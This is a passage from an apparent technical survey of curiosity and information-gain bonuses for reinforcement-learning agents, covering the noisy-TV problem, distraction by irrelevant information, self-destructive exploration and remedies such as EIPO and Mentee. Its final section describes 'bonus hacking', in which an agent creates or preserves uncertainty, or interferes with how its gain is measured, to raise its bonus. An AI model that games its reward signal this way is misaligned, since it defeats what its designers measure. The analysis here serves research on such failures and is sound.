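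For one experiment, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the maze's starting cell. The tile produced observations at random from an alphabet so large that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. Both entropy-seekers stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-seeker ignored it and explored the maze normally. He built this maze to trap the entropy-seekers, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it would.

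The agents also differed in the standard maze. With a model that treats each cell separately, the information-seeker had visited 98.8% of the reachable cells after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the entropy-seekers. The dispenser's random payouts are a mild source of noise and may account for part of that gap. With a model in which the dispenser's location is the only unknown, the information-seeker's coverage fell to 77.2%. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

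With the narrower model, the entropy-seekers collected more task reward than a Bayesian agent trying to maximise it, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this. Perhaps the dispenser's randomness kept them near it. If so, anyone who judged them by reward alone would have mistaken a fixation on noise for competence.

### What the immunity depends on

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) developed the theory behind the information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The first property holds for the same reason that the fair coin yielded no information gain.

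The agent has a good reason to watch the static until it knows that the static is random. Suppose it thinks a row of flashing lights is equally likely to follow a particular pattern or to be random. It expects to gain 0.311 bits from the first flash, and a single flash that breaks the pattern shows that the lights are random. As with the bent coin, it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in total, however long it watches.

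Leike and Hutter describe how a designer could use this limit. Lattimore's 2013 agent, BayesExp, seeks information only while the expected gain is above a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise pursues reward. The share of time it spends exploring falls towards zero. If the agent used entropy instead of information gain, a noise source could keep the expected value above the threshold forever.

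All this applies to an exact Bayesian agent whose countable list of possible environments includes the real one. It can fail if the agent updates inexactly or the real environment is missing from the list. For example, suppose the agent assumes that a screen is playing a fixed recording, a million bits long, and considers every such recording equally likely. If the screen really shows static, the agent still expects to gain one bit of information from each of the million bits it sees. It updates perfectly, but its list doesn't include randomness, so it treats each random bit as information about which recording is playing.

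Leike and Hutter give a different example of a bonus that favors the wrong action, in which an entropy-seeking agent's probabilities don't add up to 1. Action A ends the world with probability 0.9, and otherwise produces a 0 in one possible world and a 1 in the other. Action B ends the world with probability 0.5, and otherwise produces a 0 in both. An agent that leaves these endings out of its probabilities values A at 0.432 bits and B at 0.5, so it chooses B, even though only A could show it which world it is in.

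Exact updating is even harder to achieve. Leike and Hutter show that, for the full class of computable environments, a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy through successive guesses, but in general it can't determine when it has reached one. Even in Aslanides's browser version, which considers only a short list of environments, planning time grows with the square of the list's length.

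### What approximation loses

Large systems approximate these calculations with neural networks. An exact learner that has watched a coin of unknown bias for $n$ flips expects to gain roughly $1/(2n)$ nats from the next flip, or 0.0005 nats after a thousand flips. A learner that in effect remembers only the last 20 flips always expects at least about 0.025 nats. On a screen with a thousand independent pixels, it would keep expecting about 25 nats from every look. The program that kept earning rewards for learning progress on a fair coin had the same defect.

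A related problem with an ensemble is that its bonus for static fades long after its bonus for most things worth learning. Suppose each model is trained on its own $n$ samples of a screen with 200 random black-and-white pixels. The models' estimates for each pixel then have a variance of $0.25/n$ around the true average, so their total disagreement is about $50/n$. After a hundred samples it is still 0.5, whereas the models could agree on a fixed picture after very few.

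So an approximate agent may eventually leave the television but still waste most of its training there. Hou and colleagues criticize existing remedies for this, saying they need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to filter out the noise.

### Subtracting the noise

The most direct remedy is to estimate the irreducible error and take it off the bonus. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues published in 2022, has a network that predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error, $\Sigma$. Its bonus is

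$$b=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2-\lambda\,\Sigma(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. If the network underestimates the noise, the television keeps yielding a bonus. If it overestimates, the agent loses some of the bonus for things it could learn.

Hou and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to itself, while the other led to a random digit. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's bonus reached zero for both, but only after about 400 steps, and until then it was higher for the random digits.

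Curiosity-Critic, which Bhaskara and Wang proposed in 2026, learns the amount to subtract with a second network, the critic. They start from a larger objective, the improvement in the model's predictions over everything it has seen so far. If the agent doesn't discount the future, the successive improvements on each transition cancel, which leaves its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. The final error isn't known in advance, so the critic estimates it:

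$$b_t=e_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

After each observation, the model updates and the critic $\phi$ learns to predict the model's remaining error on that observation. If the critic underestimates a television's noise, the bonus stays high and the agent returns to the television, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's average final error on the learnable half, over five runs.

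| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

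The two rows for random network distillation show that its resistance to noise depends on its input. The agent's positions repeat and become familiar, but a random pattern of 200 pixels practically never repeats, so each one looks new.

The critic came within 5% of the true noise level of the random cells by step 400, long before the model had learned the other, learnable half. This is plausible, because the critic has to learn only how predictable a cell is, not what it looks like. In the last 5,000 steps the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, against 42.6% for random moves and 95.3% for an agent that knew the true noise level. However, this workshop paper used one small grid, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the method on camera images or similarly large inputs.

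A critic can also subtract too much. Bhaskara and Wang note that its estimate includes errors the network could never reduce because it is too small or trains poorly, and they regard that as an efficient use of limited capacity. But this leaves a gap in any guarantee of information seeking, since an observation could be informative in principle and earn no bonus because this particular network can't learn from it.

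### Rewarding progress

In the table, one-step learning progress did worse than random moves, even though researchers have long proposed learning progress as a cure for the noisy-TV problem. Bhaskara and Wang blame its reliance on a single noisy sample. Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, averages out that noise with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been.

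1. The agent acts, and the program calculates $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The program stores the transition in a buffer and the error in a queue of fixed size.
3. The bonus is $b_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$, where $g$ is the error model's prediction from the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. It stays at zero until the queue is full.
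4. Every $N$ steps, the program retrains the dynamics model on the buffer and the error model on the queue, whose latest entries come from before the update.

When the agent faces static, the new dynamics model is no better than the old one, so the bonus averages zero. Where the dynamics model is improving, the error model predicts a larger error than occurs, so the bonus is positive. In the test with handwritten digits, the bonus for both starting images reached zero after about 150 steps.

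The formula can penalise a first look at a new place. If $g$, trained on familiar rooms, predicts a log error of −2 and a new room produces −1, the bonus is −1. It can turn positive only after the networks have learned from the new room. This needn't prevent exploration in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues saw the bonus rise sharply when the agent reached an unexplored region. But an agent that looked only when it expected an immediate bonus might never get that far.

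Their clearest comparison uses MountainCar, a simple task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. They removed the original rewards and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. The noisy version added action-triggered noise: the agent had an extra control that, when switched on, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of bins each method visited, averaged over five runs, and the loss under noise as a percentage of the noise-free share.

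| Method | Without noise | With noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance from earlier states in the episode) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (novelty by a learned measure of distance) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
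| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The last row shows the 2017 method of Pathak and colleagues. It did about as well as any other method when there was no noise but worst when there was, as one would expect when the agent triggers the noise itself.

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least to noise, but four of the six other methods explored more when there was no noise. Under noise, it led the ensemble by 6 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the five runs, so the order of the top two is uncertain. In a three-dimensional maze, it came first with both kinds of noise, a wall of static and an idle action that produced random photographs. Without noise, EDT came first by a small margin. Oddly, Learning Progress Monitoring visited more places with either kind of noise than without.

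The mathematical support is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Hou and colleagues call their bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that a more informative observation always earns a larger bonus. They prove that the bonus is at least $I/c$, where $I$ is the information gain and $c$ is a positive constant. They also prove that a gain of zero implies a bonus of zero, and that the converse holds if different errors always imply different likelihoods. If $c=1$, the theorem allows one observation to have a gain of 1 and a bonus of 5, and another to have a gain of 2 and a bonus of 3, so an agent would choose the less informative one.

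The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. A noisy television is a problem because one place is noisier than the rest, so the theorem doesn't cover the case the method is for. The bonus the program calculates can also be negative, unlike the one in the theorem. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to analyse without the Gaussian assumption, and rely on experiments when it doesn't hold.

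### Asking several models

Joseph and colleagues take a different route and improve the ensemble. Their method, Conditional Information Gain or CIG, works with agents that plan by imagining about 15 steps ahead. An ordinary disagreement bonus would count the same uncertain corner at every imagined step. CIG subtracts whatever the earlier steps in the plan would already have revealed:

$$b_t=\log\big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-\mathbf k^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf k\big).$$

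Here $K_{tt}$ is the models' disagreement at step $t$, $\sigma^2 d$ is the estimated total noise in an observation with $d$ components, and the last term is the overlap with earlier steps. Suppose the noise term is 1 and the disagreement at some corner is 9. The first imagined visit earns $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. A second visit that would settle exactly the same disagreement earns $\ln 1.9\approx 0.64$. A disagreement of only 0.1, which static might leave behind, earns about 0.10.

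CIG had the best average of seven methods across twelve tasks, five of which included noise that depended on the agent's actions. In three noisy mazes with doors and keys, the success rates of five methods fell almost to zero. Only CIG and Plan2Explore, which uses plain ensemble disagreement, kept succeeding, and CIG succeeded more often.

An ensemble's models stop disagreeing about irreducibly random outcomes only in the limit of enough data, and only if they converge to the same average. Joseph and colleagues describe ensembles as immune to such noise "by construction", but in their own simulation of a four-legged robot in a maze, Plan2Explore covered less ground once they added noise. Noise also cut the coverage of the ensemble that Hou and colleagues tested by a third.

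CIG's derivation, like the theorem for Learning Progress Monitoring, assumes noise of the same size everywhere, so its protection against a television in one corner must come mainly from the ensemble. When Joseph and colleagues removed the noise term from a version of CIG that ignored overlap, its results on the robot maze didn't clearly change. On a noisy button puzzle, a method that multiplies plain disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode did better than CIG. That method also did better with noise than without it. Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

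None of these papers compares CIG, Curiosity-Critic and Learning Progress Monitoring with one another. If the agent already plans with an ensemble, CIG is a natural addition. With a single model, a learned estimate of the error seems a better choice than raw prediction error or one-step progress. The designer should test the method against both noise that the agent can trigger and noise that is always present, since a method can pass one test and fail the other.

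### What the failure looks like in logs

A designer can usually detect the failure by tracking the bonus over time for each location or action and the share of time the agent spends there. At a noise source, the bonus falls at first and then levels off above zero, while the agent spends more and more of its time there. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid experiment, the agent with a prediction-error bonus stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps.

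An agent may be trapped by noise if it gets a steady bonus from one source while its model's predictions fail to improve. The average bonus over the whole world is a less reliable sign, because it also stays high when an agent keeps finding new things, and it can rise when exploration is going well, as it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A long stay in one place is also weak evidence by itself, because the best policy for a task may be to stand next to a dispenser.

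The designer can check for improvement by testing the model at regular intervals on a fixed set of learnable observations, as Bhaskara and Wang did every 100 steps. This also catches approximate methods whose bonus for static fades too slowly. The test needs observations that someone already knows to be learnable, which are easy to identify on a grid where half the cells are random by design and harder to identify in a building full of people. It won't reveal when an agent is learning about something unrelated to its task.

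## Useless facts that earn the bonus: distraction from the task

An agent can ignore noise, learn something from every observation, and still neglect its task, because the formula for expected information gain has no term for whether the uncertainty being reduced affects any decision.

Suppose an agent is about to open one of two doors, and one of them hides a prize worth 10. It has time for only one look first. A note says which door hides the prize, which is 1 bit of information. A catalogue lists the stock of a shop the agent will never visit, and reading it would resolve 10 bits of uncertainty. The agent is sure to win if it reads the note, and wins half the time if it reads the catalogue. With a bonus of $\beta$ per bit, its expected totals are

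$$\text{note: } 10+\beta \qquad\qquad \text{catalogue: } 5+10\beta .$$

The note is worth 5 to the task and the catalogue is worth nothing, but the agent prefers the catalogue when $\beta$ exceeds $5/9$, or about 0.56 per bit. In general, if one relevant bit is worth $v$ and the distraction holds $k$ bits, the agent chooses the distraction when $\beta$ exceeds $v/(k-1)$.

For an expected-utility maximiser, an observation with zero information gain has zero value, because it can't change the agent's beliefs and so can't improve its decisions. But a positive gain doesn't determine how large the value is. If the prize were a million, the note would be worth 500,000 and would still contain 1 bit.

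This agent breaks the second condition for a guarantee, because it gives up task reward to learn about the shop. It doesn't break the first condition, because neither look is free when taking one rules out the other. If the agent had time for both, it would read both and lose nothing.

### Two requirements on one weight

The weight needed to overcome aversion can be much larger than the weight that causes distraction. The square-root agent loses 0.207 by learning the result of an even lottery early when the prize is worth 1, so it loses 2.07 when the prize is worth 10. The result is 1 bit, so the agent accepts it only if the weight is at least 2.07 per bit. But the agent values an even chance at the prize at 7.07, so the note is worth only 2.93 to it. It therefore prefers the catalogue once the weight exceeds $2.93/9$, or about 0.33, so no single weight makes it both accept the lottery result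 and choose the note.

The conflict depends on how much there is to learn. If the catalogue held 2 bits instead of 10, the agent would choose the note at any weight below 2.93, and a weight of 2.5 would meet both requirements. A designer could also set a separate weight for each question, but would then have to know in advance which questions matter.

The bonus for information gain eventually runs out, but this helps only a little. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work, and can instead spend a step reading a library page that gives it 10 bits. With a weight of 0.2 per bit, each page earns 2, so the robot reads until it has finished the library. If the library has 10,000 pages, the robot loses 10,000 in task reward.

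*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which the agent has nothing to learn for its task. A shop shows a customer any selection from $n$ products. The customer picks her favorite from the selection and leaves a review, which is the shop's reward: 1 if the product is her favorite of all $n$, 1/2 if it is her second favorite, 1/3 if it is her third, and so on. The shop doesn't know her ranking, but it doesn't need to, because showing her every product always earns a review of 1.

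A program that maximises reward plus weighted information gain starts by showing everything and learns her favorite. It then leaves the favorite out to learn her second choice, then leaves out both, and so on. In round $k$ it earns a review of $1/k$ and gains $\ln(n+1-k)$ nats, and it stops experimenting when

$$\beta\,\ln(n+1-k) \;<\; 1-\frac1k .$$

With 1,000 products and a weight of 0.2 per nat, this happens in round 854. By then the program has collected about 7.3 in reviews, while a program with no bonus would have collected 853.

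### Evidence from Atari games

Most tests of whether bonuses help or harm a task have used simpler bonuses than information gain. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them on 60 Atari games. Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learning programs and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell what the bonus contributed. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested each bonus with the same program, Rainbow, trained for 200 million frames.

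They tested random network distillation and the 2017 prediction-error method of Pathak and colleagues. They also tested two versions of pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens and give a larger bonus for rarer ones. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, every bonus eventually beat the baseline. Random network distillation and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points. But in six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration or worse. Across all 60 games, they raised scores in a few and lowered them by a roughly equal amount in others. The table gives scores after 50 million frames for five games with large differences in either direction.

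| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts (CTS version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 |
| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 66,996 | 0 |

One possible explanation was that researchers usually tune their bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which favors large weights. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned two of the methods on five other games. Scores rose on those games, but not generally on easy games outside the tuning set. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except with random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

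They suggest that Rainbow may already do some of what the bonus does. It stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare event without a reward for returning to it. In a shorter version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) attribute the harm in easy games to the way the bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for. Noisy Networks, which explores by adding randomness to the agent's network and leaves the reward unchanged, gave the most consistent results.

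These scores show that bonuses can reduce task performance, but they don't establish that irrelevant information was the cause. The bonuses measured novelty or prediction error, so unlearnable noise or a badly scaled bonus weight could also explain some of the losses.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons also find that the effect of a bonus depends on the task. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people with three artificial agents in Crafter, a survival game with achievements to unlock. One agent maximised entropy, another information gain, and the third a task reward designed around the game's structure. The agent with the task reward beat the other two on most of five measures of exploration and unlocked about as many achievements, on average, as adults did. The comparison favours that agent somewhat, because rewarding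 achievements also steers it towards places worth exploring. It still shows that an agent can explore a world better by pursuing a well-designed task than by pursuing information for its own sake.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) varied both the rewards and the type of memory network. In one setting, making the bonus weight 3.3 times as large destroyed performance. In another, penalties had taught the agent to stay in a safe region where it never found the reward. Both of the bonuses tested got it to move again, though it also fell more often. In a third, the choice of memory network affected performance, but adding a bonus did not.

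A bonus can also distract an agent from an informative action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small alarm environment with four possible observations and an inspection that would help the agent learn how the environment works. The bonus for an observation seen $N$ times before is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection, because the agent earns more by varying its observations.

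### Letting the bonus fade

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight as training goes on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained agent away from the best policy, and describes a weight that shrinks over time.

Suppose the agent faces the two doors in 1,000 rounds, with a new catalogue each time, and the weight on the bonus falls steadily from 1 to 0. The agent reads catalogues for about the first 444 rounds, until the weight drops below 5/9, and gives up an expected reward of 5 each time, or about 2,220 in total. After that it reads the note every time. Lowering the weight faster would reduce the loss, but in a harder task it might end exploration before the agent has found any reward.

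Fading the bonus also removes whatever protection it gave. The square-root agent will again refuse early news once the weight is too small. An agent that seeks information only for the bonus will stop looking for changes in a world it learned long ago. Fading is therefore suitable if the bonus is only a training aid, but a bonus that fades can't guarantee that the agent will keep observing.

Some bonuses need a schedule to reduce them because they don't fade by themselves. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a finding that bonuses for novelty within the current episode matter more than bonuses for novelty over the agent's lifetime when each episode has a newly generated layout. A bonus for novelty within the episode resets each time, so it can distract the agent from the task again in every new episode.

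### Switching the bonus off by a constraint

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, propose a method that adjusts the weight according to its effect on the task. They call it Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total task reward of a policy $\pi$, and let $B(\pi)$ be its expected total bonus, including the weight. The agent should solve

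$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+B(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi').$$

The agent may collect the bonus only in ways that leave its task reward at the maximum. Chen and colleagues turn this constraint into a penalty with a multiplier $\alpha\ge 0$. The agent's reward at each step then becomes $(1+\alpha)\,r+\beta b$, which has the same effect on its choices as dividing the bonus weight $\beta$ by $1+\alpha$.

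The maximum task reward is unknown, so the program estimates it by training a second policy:

1. It keeps a mixed policy, which pursues task reward and bonus together, and a task policy, which pursues task reward alone. Both use the same image-processing layers.
2. The mixed policy plays, and the program uses the recorded play to improve the task policy. This lets the task policy benefit from whatever the mixed policy discovers.
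3. When this stops helping, the task policy plays, and the program uses that play to improve the mixed policy.
4. When the mixed policy stops improving, the program estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the mixed policy earns less, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls.
5. The program returns to the second step.

In the catalogue example with a weight of 1 per bit, the mixed policy would read the catalogue first and earn 5, while a trained task policy would read the note and earn 10. This gap would raise $\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ passed 0.8, the effective weight would fall below 5/9 and the mixed policy would switch to the note.

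Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom changed position in every episode, so they kept generating a bonus. An agent with a fixed weight on its random network distillation bonus got distracted by the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell while the agent was searching and rose after the agent found the reward.

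They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one method outscores another. Random network distillation had a probability of 0.49 of beating an agent trained on task reward alone, so the bonus gave no consistent advantage. EIPO's probability of beating the same agent was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). A fading bonus did better than a fixed one, but EIPO beat the fading bonus with a probability of 0.59. In some games, such as *Carnival*, the multiplier fell late in training, so the agent needed more exploration at the end, which a bonus that only fades can't provide.

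In games where random network distillation already beat the agent without a bonus, EIPO scored slightly higher on average than an improved version of random network distillation, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EIPO's advantage over that version is therefore clearer in preventing distraction than in improving exploration. Its gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues used Pathak and colleagues' 2017 method instead of random network distillation.

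In its ideal form, the constraint comes close to the guarantee designers want. It selects the policy with the largest bonus from among those with the highest task reward. If the bonus is information gain, an ordinary reward-maximiser takes every informative look that doesn't lower its task reward and none that does. But the constraint doesn't correct an aversion to information. If the designer measures task performance by the square-root agent's own objective, early news lowers that performance, so the constraint makes the agent refuse it.

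The practical version is also weaker than the ideal one, because it compares the mixed policy with the best task policy found so far. If neither policy has found the prize, both earn the same reward and the constraint has no effect. Chen and colleagues constrain the policy and leave the bonus unchanged, whereas methods such as Generalized Reward Matching reshape the bonus.

### Paying only for information about the best action

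A designer might instead replace information gain with the value of information, roughly as the knowledge-gradient method does. That method rewards an action for how much one observation of its result is expected to improve the next decision. But Russo and Van Roy show that this reward can stop an agent from learning something useful.

Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability 0.5. Another pays 1 with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and the agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it is 0.75. A single payment from the unknown lever would raise its expected payment to only about 0.46, so the agent would still prefer the known lever. One observation therefore has no value by this measure, and the agent never tries the unknown lever. It loses an average of 0.05 per round, even though a longer trial would have been worthwhile.

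Russo and Van Roy's own method, information-directed sampling, measures information about which action is best. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the reward the agent expects to lose this round, relative to the best action, if it picks actions with probabilities $\pi$. Let $g(\pi)$ be the expected fall in the entropy of its belief about which action is best. In each round it chooses the probabilities that minimise

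$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)} .$$

In the lever example, the known lever has an expected loss of 0.05 and the unknown one 0.20. If the agent pulls the unknown lever with probability $q$, its expected loss is $0.05+0.15q$ and its information is proportional to $q$. The ratio is smallest at $q=1/3$, so the agent pulls the unknown lever a third of the time. The catalogue has no information about which door is better, so it adds nothing to $g$. In the shop example, the best selection is known from the start, and the program shows everything in every round.

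Information-directed sampling can also choose an action that is certain not to be the best. Suppose one of $K$ levers pays 1, the others pay nothing, and an extra lever pays a smaller amount that identifies the winner. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is best, so it never pulls the extra lever and has to test the others one by one. Information-directed sampling identifies the winner by pulling the extra lever once.

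Russo and Van Roy prove that with $K$ actions and rewards that range over at most 1, the total expected loss over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K H T}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which action is best. For ten equally likely candidates and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 340. A version of the method that counts information about everything has a similar limit, but $H$ is then the entropy of everything the agent doesn't know, including the catalogue.

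Information-directed sampling doesn't meet the first condition for a guarantee. It offers no reward for a lottery result that the agent can't use, so it neither breaks a tie in favor of looking nor compensates the square-root agent. It also depends on the present task, so if the operator later sends the agent to the shop, the agent will have had no reason to read the catalogue, even on a day when reading it was free.

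The method looks only one round ahead because solving the full problem is usually intractable, and even the one-round calculation can be demanding. Russo and Van Roy also assume that the agent faces the same problem every round, so an action can't close off later options.

### The danger of guaranteed exploration

In most real settings, actions can close off later options, and some can't be undone. An agent that learns by acting may therefore destroy itself, while a reader of catalogues only wastes time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this danger follows from a common standard for learning agents.

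An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position, whatever environment it is in. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Cohen and colleagues require asymptotic optimality in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose future reward approaches the maximum and stays there.

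They first prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything:

1. Take any computable course of action, such as walking off a particular ledge, and suppose the agent has recurring chances to take it but does so only $n$ times.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the agent takes that course for the $(n+1)$th time, after which it receives the maximum reward forever.
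3. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment it keeps missing a chance of permanent maximum reward, and because the real world has no heaven, its actual prospects stay clearly lower.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the assumption.

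So the agent repeats every such course of action infinitely often. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 5% after 300 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They prove the same result for weakly optimal agents, except that "recurring" there means occurring at a positive frequency.

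This applies to agents that explore by information gain. BayesExp, which has a shrinking threshold for exploring, is weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq, a related agent that is more likely to explore when the expected gain is higher, is strongly asymptotically optimal under common ways of discounting. For these agents, the conclusion holds even without the assumption about heaven. The formula for information gain counts what the agent would learn by stepping off the ledge, but not the future reward it would lose.

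An agent that values information by how useful it is may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. With suitable starting beliefs, trying the risky action at once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt would lower its expected value to less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable even though it might be missing a permanent improvement.

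The theorem has limits as a warning about actual machines. It gives no time by which the agent must be destroyed, so a robot could finish its working life first. A designer can also exclude imagined environments in which the 301st fall leads to paradise, though Cohen and colleagues want results for agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. And "incapacitated" covers harmless cases, such as a program in an enclosure with nothing dangerous in reach. But the argument shows that a guarantee that an agent will try everything is a poor substitute for a guarantee that it will accept free observations, which by definition leave every later option open.

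Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs, but sometimes it lets the mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits, the more likely it is to do this. The total amount it can learn is finite, so the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, provided that the mentors it considers possible include the real one and that it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time.

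Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers, walls, and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered one. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq, an agent that used Thompson sampling, and the mentor. Mentee let the mentor choose the action in about 6.7% of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

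In exchange, Mentee loses any guarantee of finding the best policy, because it may never learn about places its mentor wouldn't go. It also needs a mentor that explores safely. Even then, Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent as a whole is safe, because it could misjudge an unfamiliar situation and walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

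## Bonus hacking: making uncertainty in order to resolve it

The limit on how much Mentee can learn also applies to the information-gain bonus of any exact Bayesian agent whose starting uncertainty is finite. An agent can get past the limit by creating new uncertainty, preserving the uncertainty it has, or interfering with how the program measures the gain. These are all forms of bonus hacking, in which the agent raises its bonus without learning more about the world.

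### Why an exact bonus runs out

Suppose the agent is uncertain about a fixed fact $\theta$. Let $H_0$ be the entropy of its starting belief and $H_t$ the entropy after $t$ observations. The expected information gain from the next observation is $H_t-E[H_{t+1}]$. Over $T$ observations, the expected total is

$$E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(H_t-H_{t+1}\big)=H_0-E[H_T]\;\le\;H_0 .$$

Each entropy between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The entropy of a belief over a list of possibilities can't be negative, so the expected total is at most $H_0$, whatever the agent does.

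Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove the same additivity for Bayesian surprise and stress that it holds only in expectation. When the bent coin landed heads and then tails, the two surprises totalled 1.27 bits, although the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty and ended with its original belief. In a simulation with 1,000 random draws, Sun and colleagues also found that the summed surprises kept rising while the distance from the starting belief rose and fell. An exact agent can't exploit this by planning for its belief to move back and forth, because its possible later beliefs average to its present one.

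The cancellation depends on the belief staying the same between one observation and the next. Sun and colleagues assume this by requiring that $\theta$ depend only on the environment and that choosing an action tell the agent nothing about $\theta$ until it sees the result.

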